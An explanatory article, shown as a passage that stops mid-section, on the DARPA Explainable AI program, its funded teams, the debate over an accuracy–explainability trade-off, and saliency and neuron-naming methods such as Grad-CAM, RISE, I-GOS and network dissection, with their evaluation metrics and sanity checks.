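# What the DARPA Explainable AI teams built, 2017–2021, and what later research used

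## What DARPA asked for and whom it paid, 2015–2017

The Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Department of Defense agency that pays outside laboratories to develop new technology. DARPA formulated the program in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit, and the research ran from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams, each a university or company usually working with several partners, built AI systems that explain their decisions to the people who use them. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso had already used the name in a 2004 paper on "an explainable artificial intelligence system" for small-unit tactics. In lower case, "explainable AI" means the research field as a whole.

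### Why deep networks were opaque

Early AI programs applied logic to symbols that people could more or less read. They could print a trace of their inferences, and since the 1970s researchers had worked on turning these traces into explanations. But the programs were expensive to build and handled the messiness of the real world poorly. The methods that replaced them learn from data and form their own internal representations.

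A deep neural network passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through many layers of small computing units. Each unit (one neuron, or one filter channel in an image network) computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and sends the result, called its activation, to the next layer. The weights are set by training, and nobody chooses what each one means. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, has about 60 million weights. An engineer could read all of them and still not know why the network classified a picture as a cat. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes two kinds of "black box". The XAI program dealt with the first kind, a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, rather than the second, which is closed only because a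 company owns it.

Researchers already had partial remedies, and DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), cited several as promising. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) in effect ran an image network backwards. They picked one strong activation in a middle layer, set the others in that layer to zero, and passed the signal back through approximate inverses of the network's operations to the pixels. The resulting deconvolution image shows which pattern in a given photograph activated the unit.

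LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, works without access to a model's internals. To explain the output of a model *f* on one input *x*, it makes many altered copies of *x*, for instance with patches of an image greyed out, and records *f*'s output for each. It then fits a simple model *g*, typically a linear one with few terms, by minimising L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*). L measures how badly *g* matches *f*, with the weighting πₓ making copies close to *x* count for more, and Ω penalises complexity in *g*. The patches with the largest coefficients in *g* are the explanation.

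Deconvolution images and LIME are post hoc methods, meaning they explain a model after its training and leave it unchanged. Most saliency maps, which are heat maps that score how much each part of an input matters to the output, are also post hoc. In 2015, Letham, Rudin, McCormick and Madigan published Bayesian rule lists, an algorithm that learns an ordered list of if-then rules and uses the list itself to make predictions. Its prior favours few rules and short ones. A doctor can read a stroke-risk model of this sort from top to bottom, so it needs no separate explanation.

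### The call of August 2016

DARPA issued its call on 10 August 2016, briefed bidders the next day and took proposals until 1 November. It wanted systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The intended users were people with a task, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, or an operator who tests an autonomous vehicle or drone and must decide when to use it on a mission.

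DARPA told bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that the intended user was an expert in the domain but not in AI. Explanations had to give an understandable rationale, and the agency also expected systems to convey their uncertainty. Explanations did not have to persuade users or adapt to how much they knew. This audience separates the program from mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations and mostly serves people who study or build models. By July 2021, Turek, the program's later manager, also counted developers, policymakers and regulators among the users in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

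Each of the eleven teams had to deliver an explainable model and an explanation interface, the part of a system that presents explanations and lets the user question them. DARPA weighted the two equally when judging bids. It suggested three strategies for the model but required none of them.

- Deep explanation keeps deep learning but changes the training data, layers or objective so that the network learns features people can name. It also covers training a second network to write explanations in the way that captioning networks describe pictures.
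- Interpretable models replace the deep network with something more structured, such as rule lists, causal models or grammars that break a scene into parts.
- Model induction treats any finished model as a black box, experiments on it and infers an approximate model that is easier to explain. LIME was DARPA's example.

In its call, DARPA suggested two approaches that would not guarantee faithful explanations, meaning ones that reflect what actually caused the output. It noted that a second network might generate explanations without ever identifying the features the original network used. Under model induction, it also invited techniques that use story generation to "rationalize" plausible accounts of a system's reasoning. DARPA's measure of success was the user's understanding and performance, and a fluent but wrong explanation can do well on some such measures.

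DARPA set problems in two areas. In data analytics, a system would classify events in mixed data such as video, images and text, and an analyst would use its explanations to weed out false alarms. In autonomy, a simulated vehicle or other agent would use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to learn a policy, the rule it follows to choose its actions. After a mission, an operator would study the agent's explanations to decide which future tasks to delegate to it. DARPA wanted these explanations to cover high-level decisions and had little interest in motor control.

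The schedule had two phases. For the first 18 months, teams would demonstrate their systems on problems they chose. For the next 30 months, they would work on shared problems from a government evaluator, a role that went to the Naval Research Laboratory. The planned measures included user satisfaction, task performance, trust, and the user's mental model, which is the user's idea of how the system works. Experimenters test it by asking the user to describe the system or predict what it will do. Letting users correct a system's errors counted as "extra credit".

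The program seems to have replaced the common problems with a looser arrangement. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning, the program manager, and Aha, the lead evaluator, describe the second phase as evaluations on problems "selected by the system developers and the XAI evaluator". Teams working on different problems are hard to rank against one another, and the first-phase problems had little in common.

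### The twelve teams

The table is based on Gunning and Aha and on *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress briefing from the program's first year. Visual question answering (VQA) means answering a written question about an image.

| Lead | Partners | Approach | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Boston University, University of Amsterdam, Kitware | Deep networks that point to evidence and write reasons; choice of explanation by a model of the user's beliefs | Driving, StarCraft II (a strategy game); VQA, activity recognition |
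| Charles River Analytics | University of Massachusetts, Brown, Roth Cognitive Engineering | Causal model learned by experiments on a trained network; explanation as narrative | Atari and StarCraft II; pedestrian detection, activity recognition |
| UCLA | Oregon State, Michigan State | Graphs of parts and causes built on deep networks; explanation by dialogue | Household robot in virtual reality, driving; scenes from several cameras |
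| Oregon State | None | Programs whose open choices deep networks learn to make; interface for test pilots | Purpose-built strategy game, StarCraft II |
| PARC | Carnegie Mellon, Edinburgh, Michigan, West Point | Learning network joined to a model of human cognition | Simulated drone flights |
| Carnegie Mellon | Stanford | Explainable reinforcement learning; tracing decisions to training data | Simulated control tasks and games, mobile robots, educational software |
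| SRI International | Toronto, Guelph, UC San Diego | Attention mechanisms and image generators that display evidence | VQA, questions about films |
| Raytheon BBN | Georgia Tech, MIT, UT Austin | Named neurons, heat maps, similar cases and rejected alternatives | VQA |
| UT Dallas | UCLA, Texas A&M, IIT Delhi | Probabilistic logic models that the user can inspect and correct | Cooking and laboratory videos with text |
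| Texas A&M | Washington State | Simple models that mimic deep ones | Social media, news, image classification |
| Rutgers | None | "Bayesian teaching": choosing the training examples that best convey a model's inference | Images, text, VQA, film events |
| IHMC (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition) | MacroCognition, Michigan Tech | Psychological theory of explanation and ways to measure it | None; advised the other teams and the evaluator |

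The first three teams worked on both areas, the next three on autonomy only, and the five from SRI to Rutgers on data analytics only.

Some of these plans were experimental in a strict sense. Charles River Analytics proposed to find out how a network represents concepts that people use, systematically include or remove those concepts, and build a causal model of how the output changes. This resembles ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what it can no longer do. UCLA planned to use counterfactuals, changed versions of an input or situation that test what an output depends on, to reason about what would have happened had the agent acted differently. SRI and Rutgers focused more on choosing what to show the user.

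The name of a team's lead institution does not always show where the work took place. When Oregon State University announced its award, it listed Georgia Tech, MIT and Stanford among the universities DARPA had chosen, but none of the three led a team. Georgia Tech and MIT worked under the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, and Stanford worked under Carnegie Mellon.

Gunning's slides for the bidders' meeting, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), put the expected funding for each team building systems at about $800,000 to $2 million a year. At those rates, eleven teams would cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years. The awards on record fall in the upper half of the range for one team. Charles River Analytics put its four-year contract at close to $8 million. For Oregon State, the trade report *OSU Gets $6.5M DARPA Grant for AI Research* (2017) gave $6.5 million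 at the outset, while the university's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* later gave $7.1 million. The psychology work was cheaper. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) reported $808,450 over four years for that university's share.

### Does accuracy cost explainability?

DARPA assumed that there was a trade-off between predictive accuracy and explainability, which it described in its call for proposals as an "inherent tension". The best-performing methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate. In his slides for bidders, Gunning plotted more than a dozen techniques, from deep learning to decision trees, by accuracy and explainability. DARPA wanted the program to make the whole range of techniques more explainable while keeping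 performance high.

Rudin reprinted the chart as an example of "blind belief" in a myth. She objected that it was not generated from data and that its axes had no units. It also seemed to be drawn for an analyst who runs several algorithms once on a fixed dataset. In practice, she argued, analysts look at the results, fix problems in the data and try again, which is easier with a model they can understand. Her example was a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. The most accurate final models were sparse. She also cited COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors, and reported that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes was equally accurate.

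In the bidders' slides, the word "notional" appears next to the chart's explainability axis, so Gunning was not presenting the chart as a measurement. That answers part of the criticism, but the program still took its problem from the chart. Rudin's evidence counts against the assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability wherever data come as tables of meaningful features. Her evidence is weaker for images. She grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and argues only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. DARPA's test problems were mostly images, video and simulated agents, where the assumption was most defensible.

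Rudin's other objection is to post hoc explanation in general, and it applies directly to model induction. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equal to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanatory model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a user cannot tell where. Even one that gives the same outputs may get them from different features. The objection does not apply to DARPA's strategy of interpretable models, for which the call had cited the rule lists that Rudin helped invent.

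By 2021 the managers could cite a result from their own program that ran against a simple trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Turek's slides still opened with the trade-off chart, but a slide headed "XAI can improve ML performance" cited Guided Zoom, a method from the Berkeley team. Guided Zoom compares the image regions behind a classifier's leading guesses with the evidence for those classes in training, then revises the prediction. With one standard network, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird species, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dog breeds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft types. These gains are modest, and they do not settle the disagreement with Rudin, who claims that a readable model could often replace the opaque network, because Guided Zoom keeps that network and uses explanation tools to make it more accurate.

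Rudin also kept using it. She called it "phony baloney" in slides from November 2021, and her 2023 slides, on a Duke University website, show it under a heading that says interpretability versus accuracy is "a false dichotomy". *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) applied the question to requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a software system must do.

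### How to tell influence from resemblance

To credit the program with a later development, one has to show that DARPA paid for the earlier work and that the later work came from it. The evidence for payment is a paper's acknowledgements rather than team membership, since a professor on a team may have had several other sponsors. DARPA placed its contracts through other defence agencies, including the Navy's SPAWAR and the Air Force Research Laboratory, so an acknowledgement may name one of those and a contract number. An acknowledgement that names only DARPA does not show that the money came from this program, because the agency ran other AI programs in the same years.

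Later work descends directly from a program project if the two share authors or code, or if the later researchers adopted one of the project's metrics or explicitly built on its method. Resemblance is weaker evidence, because two groups can both switch off units and watch what changes simply because the idea is an obvious one to try. A similar picture or a shared word such as "explanation" doesn't show that the later work drew on the earlier project.

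Even when later research came directly from a funded laboratory, its ideas may predate the program. DARPA's call cited papers by Trevor Darrell, David Jensen, Song-Chun Zhu and Margaret Burnett, all of whom then joined funded teams, so DARPA was partly paying people to continue work they had already begun. Raytheon BBN's plan to name the concepts that single neurons detect drew on a paper that Zhou, Khosla, Lapedriza, Oliva and Torralba had presented in May 2015, two years before the program started.

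## Heat maps for image classifiers, 2016–2019

Grad-CAM draws a heat map over a picture to show which regions raise a network's score for a given class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues posted *Grad-CAM*, the paper describing the method, in October 2016, while DARPA was still taking proposals. Two funded teams later produced heat-map methods, RISE from Boston University in 2018 and I-GOS from Oregon State in 2019, and both measured their results against Grad-CAM.

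### Grad-CAM

The image classifiers of these years were convolutional networks. Each filter in a convolutional layer passes over the picture and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard classifier, each map has 14 × 14 positions. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer for Grad-CAM, their five-step method, because its filters tend to respond to high-level content such as object parts, and because its maps keep the location information that later layers lose.

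1. Run the image through the network and take the score *y* for one class, say "tiger cat", before the network turns its scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of *y* with respect to every number in every feature map *Aₖ*, which is how fast *y* would change if that number rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the *Z* positions of each map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*).
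4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together: Σₖ αₖ*Aₖ*.
5. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose one map responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "tiger cat", while another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.2. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the sum is 1.8 and the region lights up. Where they are 0 and 5, the sum is −1, and step 5 sets it to zero. Negative values often belong to another object, such as a dog next to the cat. When Selvaraju and colleagues kept these values in heat maps used to locate objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

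Grad-CAM takes little compute, since it needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its heat maps are coarse. A 14 × 14 grid can show where the cat is without showing whether its stripes affected the class score. Grad-CAM also gives each feature map a single weight for the whole picture, even if the class score depends on that map in only one corner.

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), by Zhou, Khosla, Lapedriza, Oliva and Torralba, who also wrote the 2015 paper on what single neurons detect. CAM works only on networks that average their last feature maps and feed the averages straight into the class scores, and it takes its weights directly from the network. To use CAM on VGG-16, researchers had to rebuild and retrain the network, which raised its classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM on networks of this type and also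 works on others without retraining. When the two methods were used to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM had the lower error on the network's first guess (56.51% against 57.20%) and CAM had the lower error over the top five guesses (45.14% against 46.41%).

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It scored 82% on a test set. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles because 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The heat maps were enough to suggest this problem because the misleading features were in a specific part of each image.

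The researchers multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation to get finer detail. Guided backpropagation is an older method that carries the class score back to individual pixels and discards negative signals. The result, called Guided Grad-CAM, looks like a sharp drawing of the relevant object. The researchers showed 43 crowd workers such images, made from photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which kind each image depicted. The workers chose correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

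That result concerns legibility. The researchers tested faithfulness by covering patches of each image, recording how much the class score changed, and comparing the resulting map with the heat map. The rank correlation, where 1 means full agreement, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, so none of the methods did well.

Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the right animals, which they took as a sign of robustness. Such maps could also mislead users, because they can look sensible for a class that the network has almost ruled out.

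The XAI program adopted Grad-CAM and helped to extend it, but as far as the acknowledgements show, DARPA did not pay for its invention. The 2017 conference version acknowledges grants from the National Science Foundation, the Navy, the Army and several companies, and none from the XAI program. The longer journal version of 2020 adds a "DARPA XAI grant" to Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh, one of about a dozen sources of support. Its new material includes a way to turn Grad-CAM's weights into text by naming the neurons with the largest ones. Batra and Parikh were by then at Georgia Tech, a partner on the Raytheon BBN team, and both co-wrote the team's retrospective, *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021), with Selvaraju. According to its abstract, the team began with "salience maps", lists of feature names and English sentences.

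### RISE

In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko of Boston University, a partner on the Berkeley team, thank the DARPA XAI program for partial support. Like LIME, RISE needs only a network's inputs and outputs, whereas Grad-CAM needs its gradients and feature maps. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records the class score each time. It treats a pixel as important if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

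Let *I* be the image, *f* the network's score for one class, and *M* a random mask that keeps some pixels (value 1) and blacks out the rest (value 0). The importance of pixel λ is the expected score given that the mask keeps it:

S(λ) = E[ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*) | *M*(λ) = 1 ]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying image and mask pixel by pixel. Nobody can try every mask, since an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ of them. RISE uses a Monte Carlo estimate, which means an average over a random sample of *N* masks:

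S(λ) ≈ (1 / (E[*M*] · *N*)) Σᵢ *f*(*I* ⊙ *Mᵢ*) · *Mᵢ*(λ)

The sum is the total score from the masks that kept the pixel. Dividing it by E[*M*] · *N*, the expected number of such masks, gives the average score.

Petsiuk and colleagues drew each mask on a 7 × 7 grid, keeping each cell with probability one half. They used a grid instead of switching single pixels on and off partly because scattered changes to single pixels can swing a network's output for no good reason. They enlarged the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, then cropped it at a random offset so that the cell borders fell in different places each time. The smoothing gives mask values between 0 and 1, which dim a pixel instead of hiding it.

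For example, suppose an image has two regions, A and B, and a mask keeps each with probability one half, independently of the other. The network's score is 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 with only A, 0.2 with only B and 0.1 with neither. The importance of A is the average score when A is visible, which is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. The importance of B is (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55.

Keeping A visible raises the mean score by 0.7, from 0.15 to 0.85. Keeping B visible raises it by only 0.1, from 0.45 (the average of 0.8 and 0.1) to 0.55. B's value is still about two-thirds of A's, because A is visible half the time and raises B's average. A region with no effect would score 0.5, the mean over all masks. The values rank the regions correctly, because every region starts from that same mean, but their ratios do not show relative influence.

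*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places RISE in a family of 26 methods that remove parts of the input. It sorts them by how they remove parts, what model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the effect. RISE replaces the removed parts with zeros, measures the prediction and reports the "mean when included". Other methods in the family, including the widely used SHAP, report Shapley values, a measure from game theory that averages the gain from adding a region over every order in which the regions could be added. In the example, the Shapley values are 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B.

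Because RISE treats the network as a black box, it can explain any model that turns an image into a score. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a captioning network and got separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in one caption. They also used it on the classifier ResNet50, which had detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

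This generality requires a lot of computation. The experiments used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and each mask requires a full run of the network. The sampling also leaves noise, and some of the published maps have bright specks in the background.

### The deletion and insertion metrics

Researchers had often judged heat maps by the pointing game, which counts a hit when the brightest point lies inside a box a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that this measures agreement with people. If a network recognises a car partly by the road under it, a faithful map should highlight the road, but that would count as a miss in the pointing game. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two metrics that do not rely on human annotations.

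Deletion starts from the full image and removes pixels in order of importance, most important first, while recording the network's probability for the class. If the map ranks the pixels the network used highest, the probability drops quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should rise quickly, so a large area is good. Both curves depend only on the order of the pixels, so the inflated values in the example above do not affect them.

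Petsiuk and colleagues ran both metrics on ImageNet. The sliding-window method in their comparison covers one 64 × 64 square at a time.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 (lower is better) | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 (higher is better) | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
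| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE came first in every column, although its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG16 is close to the variation between its own runs. The comparison also favors RISE because the metrics test important pixels the same way RISE finds them, by hiding parts of the image, whereas Grad-CAM doesn't use masked images.

RISE had mixed results on the pointing game. With VGG16, it led on both test collections, scoring 87.33% on PASCAL VOC and 50.71% on MSCOCO. With ResNet50, it scored 88.94% on VOC and 55.58% on MSCOCO, behind two other methods. CAM scored 90.60% and 58.4%, and a contrastive form of excitation backpropagation, which passes evidence down through the layers in a winner-take-all fashion, scored 89.20% and 57.4%. Petsiuk and colleagues responded that pointing accuracy may not reflect what caused the output, which is a fair point but applies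 equally to the VGG16 results.

### I-GOS

If a good heat map marks the pixels whose removal destroys the prediction, a program can search for those pixels directly. Fong and Vedaldi framed this search as an optimisation problem in 2017. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) improved the search with a method called I-GOS. The work came from Oregon State, and the acknowledgement lists a DARPA contract number but not the program's name.

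I-GOS blends the image with a heavily blurred copy according to a mask *M*, where 1 keeps a pixel and 0 blurs it. It looks for the mask that minimises

*f*(blended image) + λ₁‖1 − *M*‖₁ + λ₂TV(*M*)

The first term is the class score, the second penalises blurring too much, and the third, total variation, penalises ragged masks. Ordinary gradient descent is slow on this problem and often stops at a poor solution, because the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the mask. Blurring the whole image makes the class score collapse, so Qi and colleagues used the all-blurred mask to guide the search. At each step they averaged the gradient at about 20 points on the straight line from the current mask to the all-blurred one, a technique called integrated gradients, and used the average to update the mask.

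On ResNet50 at full resolution, I-GOS scored 0.0420 for deletion and 0.5846 for insertion, compared with 0.1196 and 0.5637 for RISE. I-GOS took about 6 seconds per image on one graphics card. RISE took about 62 seconds, and Grad-CAM took less than one.

Direct optimisation also exposed a weakness in the deletion metric. A few well-placed changes can break a prediction without touching what the network relied on, as an adversarial attack does. When Qi and colleagues dropped the total-variation term for VGG19, a close relative of VGG-16, deletion improved slightly, from 0.0336 to 0.0308, but insertion worsened from 0.5246 to 0.3712. The resulting ragged masks were better at destroying the prediction but much worse at marking pixels that could restore it. In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, a mask seemed to succeed just by cutting each leg. Qi and colleagues therefore argued that the two metrics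 should be used together. They also reported that I-GOS usually works poorly when the network's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong, though wrong predictions are among those a user would most want explained.

Oregon State's adoption of the metrics is direct descent in the strict sense, from one funded team to another within about a year.

### The objection to masked images

RISE, I-GOS and both metrics rely on the assumption that hiding a region shows what the network would do without it. But the network was trained on ordinary photographs, without black or blurred patches, so its score on a patched image may reflect how unusual the image is more than the loss of the region.

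The insertion and deletion metrics hide pixels in different ways, and both ways can affect the network's output. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that if pixels are added to a plain grey canvas and the visible area happens to be oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, which avoids sharp artificial edges. For deletion they kept a constant fill, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

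The choice changes the results. Qi and colleagues found that the original blur did not always reduce the network's confidence to zero, so they used a stronger one for both metrics. RISE's insertion score on ResNet50 was 0.7267 in the first paper and 0.5637 in theirs. Grad-CAM's score fell only slightly, from 0.6766 to 0.6521, which put it ahead of RISE. Qi and colleagues scored Grad-CAM on its native 7 × 7 grid, which explains part of the reversal because restoring an image in large blocks raises insertion scores. They also used a sample of 5,000 images. The scores mean little outside the set-up that produced them, and a ranking from one paper may not hold in another.

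Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove a feature consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average the model's output over the values the feature could plausibly take, given everything still visible. For a hidden patch of a photograph, that would mean filling it with many realistic continuations of the scene. Black or blurred patches are at best a crude substitute. Other methods in their survey train a separate model for each set of available features, so that no model receives unfamiliar inputs, but those methods then describe the new models as well as the user's original one.

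The measurements are still true despite the objection, because the network does give those scores to those masked images. It is uncertain whether the scores explain how the network classifies the original photograph. The same inference is equally uncertain for saliency maps of game-playing agents when researchers make them by masking parts of the screen.

### Sanity checks from outside the program

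In October 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google, published two tests of whether heat maps depend on the network at all. Their paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, acknowledges no DARPA funding.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and redrew the heat map after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others alone. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels so that they no longer corresponded to the images. They trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels, then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

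Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The signs of its values became scrambled almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several layers were randomised, because the method multiplies gradients by the image itself.

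Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines sharp transitions in a picture without any training. The outputs look very similar. They worked out why for a network with one convolutional layer. In such a network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so outlines appear even when the weights are random. A viewer can easily take a neat outline of a bird as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

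This casts doubt on the earlier test with crowd workers. They had seen Guided Grad-CAM visualizations, whose fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. Their success showed that the visualizations were easy to identify, but it could not show that the detail reflected anything the network had learned.

Grad-CAM also did not pass clearly on every measure. On the structural similarity index, its maps from randomised networks stayed as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods. Coarse, smooth maps may score high on that index whatever they show. Adebayo and colleagues do not list RISE among the methods they describe. Passing shows only that a map responds to the weights, not that it represents their effect correctly.

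*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the weight test, arguing that its outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, even a random network's map may highlight it, since there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A faithful map had to highlight only the object its network was trained to name. Guided backpropagation's maps did so and differed visibly from those of a random network. It passed the modified test, as did plain gradients. The paper concludes that such checks give no reason to prefer either method over the other.

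## Naming what single neurons detect, 2017–2020

A heat map shows which part of a picture affected a network's output, but not what the network detected there. If the map highlights an aircraft's wing, the network may have responded to wings, to grey metal or to diagonal edges. Researchers at MIT, a partner on the Raytheon BBN team, developed a method called network dissection that gives single units names such as "airplane" or "snow". It compares where a unit is active with where those things appear in the pictures. This calculation replaced most of the manual work in the 2015 paper that BBN's plan drew on, in which people looked at the images that activated each unit most strongly and wrote a description.

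Bau, Zhou and colleagues published the method in *Network Dissection* in April 2017, a month before the program's research began. They thank the National Science Foundation, a Navy-funded fellowship and several companies, but not DARPA. The acknowledgements of an extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), list the XAI program under the same contract number that Ferguson and colleagues give for the whole BBN team. DARPA therefore did not pay for the original method, but it helped pay for the later experiments in which the MIT group switched units off and on.

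### How a unit gets its name

The group changed some details over the years. In the 2020 version, the procedure for one unit is as follows.

1. Run a large set of images through the network and enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of each image.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all images. The positions above it are the unit's active region.
3. Use a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with what it shows, to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears.
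4. For each concept, divide the area that the active region and the concept share by the area that they cover together. This score is the intersection over union (IoU): IoU = |active ∩ concept| / |active ∪ concept|
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score. The researchers ignore matches below 4%.

In 2017 the threshold was stricter, at the top 0.5% of activations. The concepts came from Broden, a set of images in which people had marked most of the 1,197 concepts by hand.

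Suppose the image set has 10,000 positions, so the unit is active at 100 of them. Airplanes cover 50 positions, 30 of which are in the active region. Together they cover 100 + 50 − 30 = 120 positions, so the IoU is 30/120, or 25%. The unit covers 60% of the airplane area but gets a low score because 70 of its active positions are elsewhere. Even a unit that covered all 50 airplane positions would score only 50/100, or 50%, because the threshold always marks 100 positions, even for a rare concept. The maximum score is also low for very common concepts. If sky covers 2,000 positions, a unit that is active only on sky can score at most 100/2,000, or 5%.

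Some units might match a concept by luck, because there were more than a thousand concepts to choose from. Bau and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which has 256 units. They treated the 256 activations at each position as coordinates and rotated the axes at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units. They would have matched about as many if nameable concepts lay in every direction, so chance does not explain how closely training had aligned concepts with single units. The network did not need this alignment to be accurate, because the next layer can undo the rotation and the network can then classify images exactly as before.

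The researchers also checked the names with crowd workers. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. The workers accepted 71% of the automatic names for those units, compared with 91% of names that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Part of the gap comes from the fixed vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit that detects "the corner of a room" gets no suitable name if the vocabulary lacks that concept. Later work on automatic neuron descriptions tried to remove this limit.

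### Removing units from a classifier

A unit's name describes only a correlation between its activity and a concept. A unit may be active on images of snow even if later layers don't use its output. Researchers can test whether they do by ablation, which means forcing the unit's output to zero.

In early ablations of this kind, Morcos, Barrett, Rabinowitz and Botvinick (2018) reported that units which responded to a single class were no more important to overall accuracy than other units, and warned that studying them could mislead. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed the result in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which the XAI program partly funded, but showed that removing a unit could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing the average. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise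 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls reduced the network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

Choosing the worst-hit of 365 classes will exaggerate the damage somewhat, since some class always does worst by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test on randomly rotated axes and found that removing real units did more concentrated damage than removing random mixtures of units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found uneven effects, with some units mattering for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

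Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran the fullest version of the experiment, reported in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a paper in the journal PNAS that acknowledges the XAI program. They dissected a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and often several units matched the same concept.

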